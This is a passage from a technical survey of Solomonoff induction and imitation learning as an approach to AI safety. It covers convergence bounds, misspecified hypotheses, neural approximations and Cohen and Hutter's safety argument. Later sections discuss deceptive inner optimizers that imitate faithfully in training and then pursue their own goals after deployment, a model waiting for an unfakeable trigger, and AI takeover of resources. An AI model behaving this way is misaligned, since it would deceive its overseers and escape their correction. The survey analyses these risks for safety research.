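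The estimates eventually settle on the right forecast, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. An imitator that has to act must stop revising its estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, nobody can follow the procedure. Sterkenburg shows that allowing predictors that are even less computable only repeats the problem at a higher level, and concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

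Sterkenburg also points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some universal machine and some limit on computing time. So we can't infer anything about how well a system predicts just from the claim that it approximates Solomonoff induction.

### What a different universal machine changes

Changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be enormous. Given a universal machine U and any program q, we can define a machine V that runs q if its input is 0, and runs the rest of the input on U if the input starts with 1. V is also universal, and every program for U is only one bit longer on V, but q takes just one bit on V even if it takes a million on U.

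If we fix two machines and then study longer and longer sequences, the complexity per symbol becomes the same on both. But Sterkenburg notes that if we fix the sequence first and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Someone building an imitator is in the second situation, because they have one demonstrator and a limited record.

Suppose the demonstrator's program takes 1,000 bits on U, and a rival that behaves differently in certain situations takes 1,060. The demonstrator's program then starts with 2⁶⁰ times the rival's weight. If the rival takes 200 fewer bits on another machine, and the demonstrator's program still takes 1,000, the rival starts with 2¹⁴⁰ (about 10⁴²) times the weight of the demonstrator's program. The table gives the amount of demonstration needed to make the odds even.

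| Evidence against the rival | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 1 bit at every step | 140 |
| 0.01 bits at every step | 14,000 |
| 10 bits, once in a million steps | 14 million |
| None until an event that has not happened yet | No number is enough |

Someone who acts once a minute for 16 hours a day would take about 40 years to supply 14 million steps. The bound in the convergence theorem stays at 693 nats throughout, because it depends only on the length of the demonstrator's program.

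Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen machine can make AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal mixture to plan for reward, perform very badly. One of their priors puts most of its weight on worlds where any departure from a certain policy ends all reward forever. As long as that policy earns some reward, the agent keeps following it and never learns that departing from it would not end all reward. An imitator that acts alone could stay wrong in the same way, because no demonstration corrects it.

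What counts as simple also depends on what the history records. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy imagines an AI that learns from a camera until someone throws a towel over it. Covering the camera doesn't change the laws of physics. But "every pixel is black" is a very short description of what the camera records, so the hypothesis that physics changes when every pixel goes black is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that it doesn't. Choosing a universal machine with sensible basic operations would not remove this problem.

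### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the worry about the choice of universal machine by pointing to convergence. The mixtures for any two universal machines dominate each other, so if a computable process generates the data, their forecasts converge with probability 1. Defenders answer the worry about computability by proposing an approximation. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they can't give both answers, and Sterkenburg supports the point.

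Convergence requires each mixture to give positive probability to anything the other gives positive probability. But every computable approximation misses some computable sequences, and two approximations can miss different ones. Suppose two companies build imitators of the same person, but only the first company's list of programs includes the person's. The first imitator's forecasts converge to the person's behaviour, but the second's may not, even if both receive the same data forever.

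The companies could agree on a list in advance. But then they would be assuming something about the person, which a universal method was supposed to make unnecessary. Sterkenburg thinks that every learning method we can actually run depends on assumptions of this kind, and that researchers should ask what those assumptions are and which data suit their method.

The dilemma seems more serious for a general theory of reasoning than for imitation. An imitator doesn't need a universal list of hypotheses if its list covers everyone it might copy.

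### Is a person one of the programs?

Nobody knows whether a program could give exactly the right probability for everything a person might do. Sterkenburg finds it hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's joke that, as far as he knows, nature isn't subject to the same limits on computation as statisticians.

A close match is enough for good forecasts, however. For any hypothesis ν, whether or not it is the demonstrator,

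ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) = ln( μ(x) / ν(x) ) + ln( ν(x) / ξ(x) ).

By dominance, the last term is at most ln(1/w(ν)) on every run. Averaging over the demonstrator's runs gives

expected Σ KL(μ||ξ) ≤ expected Σ KL(μ||ν) + ln( 1 / w(ν) ).

So the mixture does almost as well as the best program on its list. If that program diverges from the person by a billionth of a nat per step, it adds only 0.001 nats to the limit on the mixture's total divergence over a million steps. If it diverges by 0.01 nats per step, it adds 10,000 nats, and the limit keeps growing with further steps.

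Another worry is that a computer that is part of the world cannot hold a complete model of it, since the model would have to include the computer. Cohen replies that an imitator doesn't need such a model and only has to be larger than the person it models. The history already contains the world's responses, so the hypotheses only have to explain the person's choices.

This answer works well if the person reacts only to what the history records. But people also read the news, fall ill and talk to friends. If the history omits these events, a program that predicts the person exactly has to work out the events' probable effects, and may have to model much of the person's surroundings.

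### When every hypothesis is wrong

If the demonstrator isn't among the hypotheses, Bayes' rule favours those with the lowest log loss, which may not be the safest. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy discusses a sequence whose even positions follow a rule, while no hypothesis correctly describes the odd ones. A Bayesian predictor may fail to learn the rule for the even positions, even though one of its hypotheses has that rule exactly right.

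To see how, suppose an employee alternates between two kinds of decision. On odd steps the employee picks a starred restaurant one time in three. On even steps a stranger asks for a client's savings, and the employee always refuses. The imitator starts with only two hypotheses, weighted equally.

| | Starred restaurant | Refuses the stranger | Loss per pair of steps, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
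| Strict hypothesis | 1/2 | 1 | 0.057 |
| Loose hypothesis | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.043 |

The last column is the KL divergence from the employee. The strict hypothesis matches the employee exactly on the decision that matters, but it diverges more on restaurants than the loose one does on the stranger. After 1,000 pairs, the odds are typically about 550,000 to 1 in favour of the loose hypothesis. An imitator that follows it hands over the savings about once in every 25 requests.

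Asking for help would not solve this, because the theorems about querying assume that the employee's own program is on the list. With the travel-agency simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the strict hypothesis would leave the top set after the employee had answered about 2,400 pairs. The remaining hypotheses would then agree, so the imitator would have no reason to query.

The full universal mixture does better than this short list. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) describes an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences that follow a computable pattern only at some positions. For example, in 00 11 00 00 11, the first bit of each pair can be anything, but the second always repeats it. The mixture's error at the predictable positions tends to zero, even if no program could generate the rest of the sequence. So the mixture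 would eventually learn to refuse the stranger, however the employee chose restaurants.

But it may learn slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns the errors at the predictable positions add up to infinity. The sum of their squares is finite, but the proven upper bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. If the error at the nth such position were 1/n, the squares would add up to about 1.6, while the errors would add up to about 14 after a million positions and keep growing. For rules that a program can evaluate within a fixed computable time limit, they prove a smaller upper bound on the sum of squares, which is polynomial in the program's length.

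### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy's own response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis could specify that the employee always refuses the stranger and leave everything about restaurants unspecified. The sets are convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their members. An infra-Bayesian agent finds each plan's worst expected result across the distributions in the set, then picks the plan for which that result is best. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected result is at least that good.

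Suppose the chance that an unfamiliar action harms a client is somewhere between 1 and 40 percent. A harmless action earns 2 points, a harmful one loses 2, and asking the employee earns 1. An agent that averages evenly over the range puts the risk at 20.5 percent and expects 1.18 points from acting, so it acts. An infra-Bayesian agent judges the action by the worst case, a 40 percent risk, in which acting earns 0.4 points on average, so it asks.

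Kosoy warns against averaging over the set, because this turns it back into a single distribution that may be wrong. But an imitator needs definite probabilities to sample from, and the set gives it only a range. The infra-Bayesian rule also needs a score for each result, which a pure imitator doesn't have. Cohen's querying imitator is similarly cautious and needs no score, but its guarantees hold only if the demonstrator is among its hypotheses. Nobody seems to have combined the two approaches into a theorem about imitation.

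### A demonstrator who predicts the imitator

Cohen's argument about size fails if the person also models the imitator. For example, an employee might try to predict what the imitator will do and act accordingly. An exact model of the employee would then contain a model of the imitator, which would contain a model of the employee, and so on. The imitator and the employee can't each be larger than the other. Kosoy says that agents trying to predict one another can't all be among one another's hypotheses, because this leads to a paradox.

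The paradox is clearest when an employee always chooses whichever of two actions the imitator gives the lower probability. If the imitator gives A a probability of 0.9, the employee chooses B. The forecast can be right only if it gives each action a probability of exactly 1/2 and the employee then chooses by flipping a coin.

Reflective oracles, which came up in the debate about misleading hypotheses, rely on this exception. Such an oracle answers whether a program's chance of choosing A is above 1/2, but it may answer at random if the chance is exactly 1/2. This allows all its answers to be consistent, even about programs that consult it.

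Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a set of hypotheses for agents that are part of the world they predict. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The set includes all computable universes, as well as universes that contain other agents of the same kind. The true universe is then among the hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth, and the agents' predictions of one another converge to the truth. But no ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, so this solution is even further from anything we could run.

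These agents also treat their own actions as evidence, which made the imitator with the prize and the frog certain of something false. Meulemans and colleagues describe a case where an action is real evidence. Two copies of one AI play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the copies reason identically, one copy's decision to cooperate is good evidence that the other will cooperate too. But if the copies are imitators that sample their actions, each makes a separate random draw, so when both already know the forecast, one copy's action is no evidence about the other's.

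The prior also favours universes whose inhabitants resemble one another, because one program can describe them all. An imitator with this prior would give extra weight to hypotheses in which it and the demonstrator run similar programs. It would then treat its own mistakes as evidence that the demonstrator makes them too.

### Predicting in a reasonable time

In 1964, Solomonoff suggested limiting the programs' running time. The time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A computer can find it by trying every program, but this takes far too long. *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) proves that a fast way to estimate Kᵗ(x) would be enough for fast universal prediction.

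If some efficient randomised algorithm can take any string x and time limit t and return a number between K(x) and roughly Kᵗ(x), then a single predictor works for every source that a program of s bits can generate within t steps. That predictor runs in time polynomial in t.

The obvious method would be to run random programs as before, but with a time limit on each, and discard those that disagree with the history. The time this takes grows exponentially with the history's computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits a description needs if it must also run quickly. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the depth can be about as large as s, so this method could take around 2ˢ steps.

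Hirahara and Nanashima avoid this by cutting the history into blocks. Their predictor gives the random programs all the earlier blocks as free input and requires them to reproduce only the part of the current block seen so far. The depths of the blocks add up to little more than the depth of the whole history, so when there are many blocks, most have little depth, and sampling is fast for those.

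The predictor's forecasts are within total variation distance ε of the true probabilities at all but a fraction δ of the positions. If the predictor is given the sequence length in advance, the sequence has to be about s/(ε²δ) steps long. For a source of s = 1,000 bits and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about a million steps, ignoring constants.

That guarantee would do little to make an imitator safe. It does not cover 100,000 of the million positions, and at each of the others the predictor could still assign a 10 percent probability to a disaster. Lowering ε and δ to one in a million would raise the required length to about 10²¹ steps. Hirahara and Nanashima also prove that, in general, no method can succeed with fewer than about s/ε² steps, even with unlimited computing time. For these values, that is 10¹⁵ steps.

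The guarantee also covers only histories that the source generates, so it doesn't apply once the imitator's actions enter the history. And the predictor returns only samples, not the probabilities from separate hypotheses that a querying imitator compares.

The assumption is probably false, because it conflicts with secure cryptography. A good cipher turns a short secret key into a long string that looks random to every fast algorithm. The key and the cipher together form a short, fast program for that string, so an efficient universal predictor would learn to predict it and break the cipher. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty because its method needs only approximate samples from the time-bounded universal distribution, and those samples don't have to match a given history.

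Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a family of efficient predictors without relying on any unproven assumption. If any efficient algorithm can predict a source's next bit to every fixed accuracy, some member of the family can match it. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because each member has its own time limit. The sequence that one member fails to predict takes longer to compute than that member's limit allows, and a member with a higher limit can learn it. They warn that the construction may be too slow to be practical.

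Narrower classes of hypotheses allow fast predictors with firm limits on their mistakes. Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) replaces Kolmogorov complexity with computable measures, such as the size of a sequence after LZ77 compression, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones. Another measure counts the steps needed to build a sequence by joining pieces already made. A sequence of more than a million A's can be very simple by this measure, because doubling a single A twenty times produces it.

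The predictors run in polynomial time, and some need little more time than it takes to read the sequence. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) adds more measures and examines how much speed a predictor must give up to cover a richer class. The guarantees apply to deterministic sequences that are simple by these measures. A short program can generate the digits of π, but they hardly repeat, so they would count as complex. A person's actions are neither deterministic nor highly repetitive, so we cannot yet infer much from these guarantees about imitating people.

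## Do trained neural networks inherit any of the guarantees?

Nobody can compute the universal mixture, but with enough computing power, a neural network can learn to approximate it by training to predict the output of randomly chosen programs. In theory, the network with the lowest possible error on this task makes the same forecasts as the mixture. Real networks fall slightly short of that. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves that this shortfall worsens forecasts only slightly on average over all demonstrators, but can make the forecasts for a particular demonstrator useless.

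### How training could produce a mixture

A neural network computes its forecasts from a large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts these to lower the log loss. Suppose we make each training sequence by drawing a program ν with probability w(ν), running it, and showing the network only the output. By the definition of the mixture, the sequence then begins with x with probability ξ(x). If ρ (the Greek letter rho) stands for the network's forecasts, its expected log loss over a run is

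expected loss of ρ = expected loss of ξ + KL(ξ||ρ).

Only the divergence depends on the network, so a network with the lowest possible loss predicts exactly as the mixture does. If we trained a network on the three-program example, eight in nine of the sequences that begin with nine A's would continue with another A, so the network would have to predict another A with probability 8/9 to reach the lowest loss.

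Because the parameters stay fixed after training, the network must adapt to a new sequence in its forward pass, the calculation that turns the history into a forecast. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Only the network's forecasts have to match the mixture's, so it doesn't have to list hypotheses or store posterior weights.

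### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, were the first to train networks in this way on the output of a universal machine. They designed a programming language with seven instructions, generated random programs in it, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps, keeping at most 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they adjusted the sampling to produce interesting programs 137 times as often. They proved that such an adjustment keeps the mixture universal if every program can still occur. The adjustment has the same effect as choosing a different universal machine.

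The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The two most successful kinds were the transformer and the LSTM. The transformer, which language models use, uses all the previous symbols in a fixed window. The LSTM is an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward.

They couldn't compare these networks with the exact mixture over programs, so they also trained networks on a simpler source, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits. An efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for this source, and the largest transformer and the largest LSTM both matched it. This is good evidence that a forward pass can do Bayesian averaging, at least over a simple class of hypotheses.

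The evidence about random programs is weaker. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had a lower loss than an upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss, calculated from the lengths of the programs. But that limit is loose, so a loss below it doesn't show how close a network is to the mixture. Transformers trained on program output also became slightly more accurate at other tasks, such as reversing strings. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers usually predicted poorly, while LSTMs did better. An imitator's single history, if it never resets, would also become longer than its training sequences.

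Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, replaced the random programs with LSTMs whose parameters were random. Each LSTM turned a stream of characters into a partly predictable one, which could become the input of another. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million such sequences and tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, none of which they had seen. The transformers needed clearly fewer bits per character than the 8 needed for blind guessing, and they beat a simple statistical model that predicts from the last few characters. Larger transformers did better. When Bloem then trained one on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it converged about a million sequences sooner than a transformer that started from scratch.

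The same transformers failed on some very simple patterns. One repeatedly gave six new random bits followed by the same six in reverse. A short program can predict the reversed bits with certainty, so a close approximation to the universal mixture would soon do so too. Bloem accepts that "universal" slightly overstates what the method achieves.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) goes further by having a generator search for useful training data while the learner trains on it. Both start with random parameters, yet the learner steadily improves at predicting natural data. The experiments used models with fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

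### Language models as universal predictors

Developers train language models on human text, so by the equation above, training moves the models towards whatever mixture of processes produced the text. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the stronger claim that these models approximate universal induction, and that this explains how they generalise.

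Direct tests have given mixed results. In 2025 Cole Wyeth tested several sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on 10,000 binary sequences generated by random programs. Every size easily beat statistical models that use only recent bits, and did almost as well as a transformer trained specifically on program output. But the larger versions were not consistently better than the smaller ones.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, used dominance to set a stricter test. If a mixture gives a weight of 0.10 to a simple counting rule, which predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred, the mixture can't fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind that rule. They tested 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on sequences of digits from a known class of programs. After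 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the counting rule, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three best levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind.

The gap would also level off at 7 to 13 bits for a mixture that gave the counting rule a weight between about 1/130 and 1/8,000. The test therefore rules out a particular prior for the three best models, but not a Bayesian mixture in general. A gap that keeps growing is harder to reconcile with any mixture that includes the rule. The models also gave some probability to continuations that no program in the class could produce. This is unsurprising for models trained on other data, but an imitator with the same fault could take actions its demonstrator never would.

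### A small error on average

Li and Teng ask what remains of the convergence theorem when a network only approximates the mixture. They measure the approximation error by η (the Greek letter eta), the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss over a whole run may exceed the mixture's:

KL(ξ||ρ) ≤ η.

If we draw demonstrators from the prior and average over them, the network's expected total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most ln 2 · η, or about 0.69η. This follows from an exact equation:

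average error of ρ = average error of ξ + squared gap between ρ and ξ,

where we add up the gap over the mixture's own runs. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. Any other forecast is further from them on average, and the extra squared distance is exactly its squared gap from that average.

For one particular demonstrator μ, the guarantee is much weaker:

expected total squared error ≤ 1.1 · ( log₂(1/w(μ)) + η/w(μ) ).

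The first term accounts for the usual error made while learning which hypothesis is true. The second arises because the demonstrator's runs may make up as little as a fraction w(μ) of the mixture's runs. In that case, an error confined to those runs is weighted by only w(μ) in η, so the network's error on them can be 1/w(μ) times as large as η.

Under the universal prior, 1/w(μ) is about 2^K(μ). Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable. For every η above zero, however small, there are infinitely many demonstrators for which some predictor within η of the mixture has a total squared error of at least a constant times

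K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ).

The predictor that fails may be different for each demonstrator, so the theorem doesn't say that any one network fails on all of them.

### A demonstrator of 50 bits

Suppose η is 0.001 bits over an entire run and the demonstrator has K(μ) = 50. The exact mixture's total squared error for this demonstrator is at most 50 · ln 2, or about 35. The network's extra error, averaged over all demonstrators, is below 0.0007.

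Li and Teng's proof builds a predictor that nevertheless fails. The proof uses a demonstrator that opens with an irregular string of A's and B's and then chooses A forever. If the opening takes about 50 bits to describe, the mixture gives it a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The predictor copies the mixture except after this opening, where it treats the next N actions as fair coin flips.

Each coin-flip forecast adds at most 1 bit to the predictor's loss, and only in the one run in 2⁵⁰ that starts with this opening. The average added loss is therefore at most N · 2⁻⁵⁰ bits, which stays within 0.001 as long as N is no more than about 1.1 trillion. This demonstrator always starts with the opening, so the predictor then gives B a probability of 1/2 at 1.1 trillion consecutive steps, or about 36,000 years at one action per second, although the demonstrator chooses A every time. The total squared error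 is about 560 billion, ignoring constants, compared with 35 for the mixture.

A network that reads only 256 symbols can't make a trillion errors, but it could treat every action after the opening as a coin flip. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, because the opening appears about once in 10¹⁵ sequences drawn from the training source. To bring η · 2^K(μ) down to 1, training would have to reduce η to about 10⁻¹⁵ bits. With η = 0.001 bits, the term is about 1 for a demonstrator whose K(μ) is only 10 bits.

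These figures describe what the approximation error permits, but nobody has shown that training produces such a predictor. Still, they mean that a low average loss isn't enough to show that the convergence theorem applies to a network that imitates one complicated person.

### Between the average and the worst case

Another theorem covers everything between these extremes. Suppose we test the network on demonstrators drawn from a different prior w′, and no demonstrator's weight is more than C times its weight in training:

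w′(ν) ≤ C · w(ν) for every hypothesis ν.

Then the average extra squared error is at most

ln 2 · ( √(log₂ C) + √(C · η) )².

With C = 1, this is the average-case guarantee. If the test involves a single demonstrator, C is 1/w(μ), and the limit grows as it does in the worst case. The table uses η = 0.001.

| Demonstrators in the test | C | Limit on extra squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The same mix as in training | 1 | 0.0007 |
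| A family with 1 percent of the training weight | 100 | 5.8 |
| A family with a millionth of the weight | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| One demonstrator of 50 bits | 2⁵⁰ | 780 billion |

Developers can therefore protect a rare but important group by adding examples of it. If travel agents make up 1 percent of the new training mix, the limit for them is 5.8, however rare they were before. This works only for groups the developer thought to include. The limit applies to the average error over travel agents, not to the error for any one of them.

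Changing the universal machine also changes the prior. If complexities on two machines differ by up to 25 bits, C can be as large as 4²⁵, which is 2⁵⁰ again.

Li and Teng explore changes to training as well. If developers square the total log loss of each run and minimise the average, rare runs with very high loss have more influence. The term η/w(μ) is replaced by its square root, which reduces it from a trillion to about a million in the 50-bit example, although η now measures the excess in the squared loss. They also suggest sorting the training tasks into categories and minimising the error in the worst category.

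A network trained on limited data may assign a probability of 0 to something that never occurred in training but can occur under ξ. A single such case makes KL(ξ||ρ) infinite. Li and Teng show that the average guarantee still holds if we measure the network's gap from the mixture by squared error instead. The part of the error that comes from limited data then shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. The proof covers only sequences of the training length, and they leave open whether the result holds for longer ones.

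### Rare actions

A network can predict a demonstrator accurately and still make rare, disastrous actions much more likely than the mixture does. Suppose the mixture gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a billion at some step. A network could give that action a probability of one in 1,500, which is more than 600,000 times as high, and add less than 0.001 bits to its loss. The increase is so small because this direction of the divergence gives little weight to actions that the mixture almost never takes.

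The network can deviate further in rare situations. If a situation arises in one of every million of the mixture's runs, an average error of 0.001 bits allows an error of 1,000 bits in that situation. That is enough for the network to take the disastrous action with near certainty. It would also be enough for a misleading hypothesis that deviates only when a rare event occurs.

The experiments with trained networks mostly measured average loss or accuracy. Grau-Moya and colleagues evaluated their networks on 6,000 sequences at a time. If a network misbehaved on one sequence in a million, a test of that size would have about a 0.6 percent chance of including such a sequence. Good results on these tests are evidence that networks predict well in common situations, but they provide almost no evidence about the chance of a rare disaster. The Mixtral experiment suggests that reward training can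 select for behaviour that such a test would miss.

A trained network also lacks the separate forecasts that the querying imitator compares, because its forward pass returns only one combined forecast. If that forecast assigns an action a probability of 0.19, we can't tell whether all the plausible hypotheses assign it 0.19 or some assign it 0.1 and others 0.4.

### Is gradient descent close enough to Bayes?

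The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model with goals of its own. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Evan Hubinger objected that the paper on online imitation avoided this problem entirely by assuming that the trained model is a perfect Bayesian.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the Bayesian part is the process that selects among models, and that the paper's results limit what a selected model with goals of its own can do. Hubinger accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the work, but still thought most of the danger came from how Bayesian updating differs from gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its error.

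Kosoy called the original objection completely unfair, arguing that the inner alignment problem exists even for a perfect Bayesian, so solving it in that case is progress. Kosoy considered the lack of a good mathematical theory of deep learning a separate and broader problem. Another participant agreed that the two problems should be treated separately, because networks can fail in new situations without having any goals.

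Shah and Kosoy seem right that the Bayesian problem is real, since nothing in Christiano's argument depends on gradient descent. But solving it doesn't settle Hubinger's worry. Hubinger compared gradient descent to a search that finds only the most probable hypothesis. Poland and Hutter showed that a predictor that follows one hypothesis can make errors in proportion to 1/w(μ). Such a predictor also has no rival forecasts to compare.

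Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and asking for help when they disagree. Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that larger ones seem to vary even less, so they may share the same mistakes.

Some researchers hope to show that training approximates a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The forum post *Proof idea* sketches an argument that treats transformers as universal machines with limited time and memory, but some steps still lack proofs. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction will explain why deep networks generalise so well. Even if networks are biased towards simple functions, Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit that bias.

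Kosoy also proposed, three years before Grau-Moya and colleagues published their results, to train a predictor on synthetic environments drawn from a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior. The predictor earns nothing if it asks for help. If it makes a forecast, it earns

1 − (1 − δ) · (largest value of (p + ε)/(q + ε) over all outcomes),

where p is the predicted probability of an outcome, q is the true one, and δ and ε are small numbers. A perfect forecast earns δ, slightly more than asking. With δ = 0.1 and ε = one in a million, a predictor that gives a probability of 1/1,000 to something impossible earns about −900. Unlike log loss, this reward heavily penalises overestimates of rare outcomes. Kosoy thought the formula was probably not quite right but that something similar might work.

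Hubinger objected that the reward doesn't determine what the trained model aims at. A deceptive model could perform perfectly in training and wait for a signal that no trainer can fake, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody has factored. Kosoy replied that a model trained only on synthetic environments cannot tell training from use, provided the real environment comes from the same prior. Hubinger doubted that such a model could compete with one trained on real data. Bloem found that synthetic data sped up later learning from real text, which supports Kosoy on one narrow point.

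Kosoy estimated that testing a system in n synthetic environments, each for as long as the system will later run, could reduce its probability of failure to about 1/n. This probability is again an average over the prior, and Kosoy noted that such bounds depend on the true environment's prior weight. In a particular 50-bit environment, the failure rate can be 2⁵⁰ times the average. Guaranteeing a failure rate below 1 percent there would require an average below about 10⁻¹⁷, and therefore roughly 10¹⁷ test runs without a failure.

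## Would a faithful imitation of people be safe?

To show that imitating people is safe, one has to show both that the imitator would do what people would do and that what people would do is good enough. The theorems in the earlier sections concern only the first claim. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue for both, at least with respect to human extinction.

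They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would differ from people in both respects, so it would be a very poor imitation. But an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a catastrophe should be able to defend every step of the story.

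The argument for safety depends mostly on the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. A takeover is easy to distinguish from human behaviour once it has started, but training can compare the imitator with people only in situations that have already come up. A hypothesis can match the demonstrator perfectly until a new situation arises and then diverge, and the convergence theorem doesn't rule out such late departures.

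A theorem by Cohen and colleagues comes closest to proving the premise. It limits how likely an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help is to do something the demonstrator never would, provided the demonstrator is among the imitator's hypotheses. But Cohen and Hutter's argument covers all imitators, including those that never ask for help, and for these the premise is only plausible.

The argument also applies only to systems that learn purely by imitation, so it doesn't cover a language model that goes through reward training after it has learned to imitate. Cohen and Hutter think reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term pose a serious extinction risk, and they want regulators to restrict those agents without heavily burdening imitators.

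### Could part of the imitator have goals of its own?

Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an imitator could cause a catastrophe. One is Christiano's argument about misleading hypotheses. None of their replies to the other five is a theorem, although one follows largely from Bayes' rule.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that very good prediction may require decisions about what to pay attention to. A component that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over the world's resources. The component might therefore try to take control of those resources to predict better.

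Cohen and Hutter answer that the component would probably not model itself as able to affect the world. To choose well, it needs a model of what its choices do, and two models fit all its experience. In the simpler one, a choice affects only the current calculation, which ends when the forecast comes out. In the other, the calculation runs on a computer on Earth, and an unusual choice might affect things outside the calculation, for example by making the hardware malfunction. The component has no reason to try this, because no choice has ever visibly had such an effect.

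The second model needs an additional rule for working out what would follow from choices the component doesn't make. One could object that the second model needs nothing extra, because a component that predicts people already needs a detailed model of the Earth, including the computer. But the model of the Earth covers only the choices the component actually makes. To plan, the component must also consider choices it doesn't make, and nothing in physics specifies how to insert such a choice into the world.

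This seems a good reply for a single forecast, but nobody has estimated how many bits the additional rule takes. More experience wouldn't widen the gap between the models, because both fit the past equally well. The reply is also weaker for a system that runs searches or other programs before it gives a forecast, because its choices then have visible effects outside the calculation.

In 2023 Yudkowsky made the related argument that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must itself contain the ability to do so, and that using this ability might reveal that the best way to reach most goals is to control people. Cohen and Hutter object that a plan has no effect until something carries it out. Suppose the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and making payments. The simulation leaves a list of emails and payments in the computer's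 memory, but nothing sends them. They add that human planning is good but a little lazy, so predicting it doesn't require a planner that would use every available resource.

The ability to plan isn't enough for a takeover, but an imitator also carries out the action it expects from the person. If the person would send an email, the imitator will send it too, so the danger depends on what the person would write.

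The most popular argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. Applied to imitation, the argument is that a network might contain a component that has its own goals and understands how training works. The component would imitate people accurately during training so that the updates didn't change its goals, then pursue those goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning agents, and that the paper claims only that this might happen.

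They doubt that the component would have the necessary beliefs. It would have to believe that its world continues after the next update, and that whatever exists then is still itself. Neither belief helps it predict people, so training wouldn't select for them.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the component could protect itself from gradient descent. Some other part of the network must predict what a person would do, and during training the component is useful only for passing that prediction on, which a fixed connection could do. Its parameters would reduce the loss more by doing something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them. They compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings, then gradually loses its ability to identify artists when it trains only on pictures.

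Cohen and Hutter don't regard this argument as conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. A commenter had already raised a difficulty in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen's 2019 forum post. If the component always works out what its trainers want and does it, a small change to its goals doesn't change its forecasts or the loss, so gradient descent doesn't push against those goals. The commenter expected such a component to become smarter while its goals stayed fixed. Cohen and Hutter's point about parameters that could do more useful work is a partial answer, but only experiments could show which effect is stronger. There is no such erosion in a Bayesian mixture.

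### Could the imitator misunderstand what people are doing?

Two of the arguments do not depend on a hidden component. The researcher David Krueger argued in 2019 that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". An imitator given some competent human actions might adopt the simpler description and later pursue X by the best possible means, which could include taking control of everything.

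Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all its data. No person has ever acted optimally in that extreme sense, even when spending hours on the wording of a paper. A model in which people act optimally in a few special situations, but like people the rest of the time, would be needlessly complicated.

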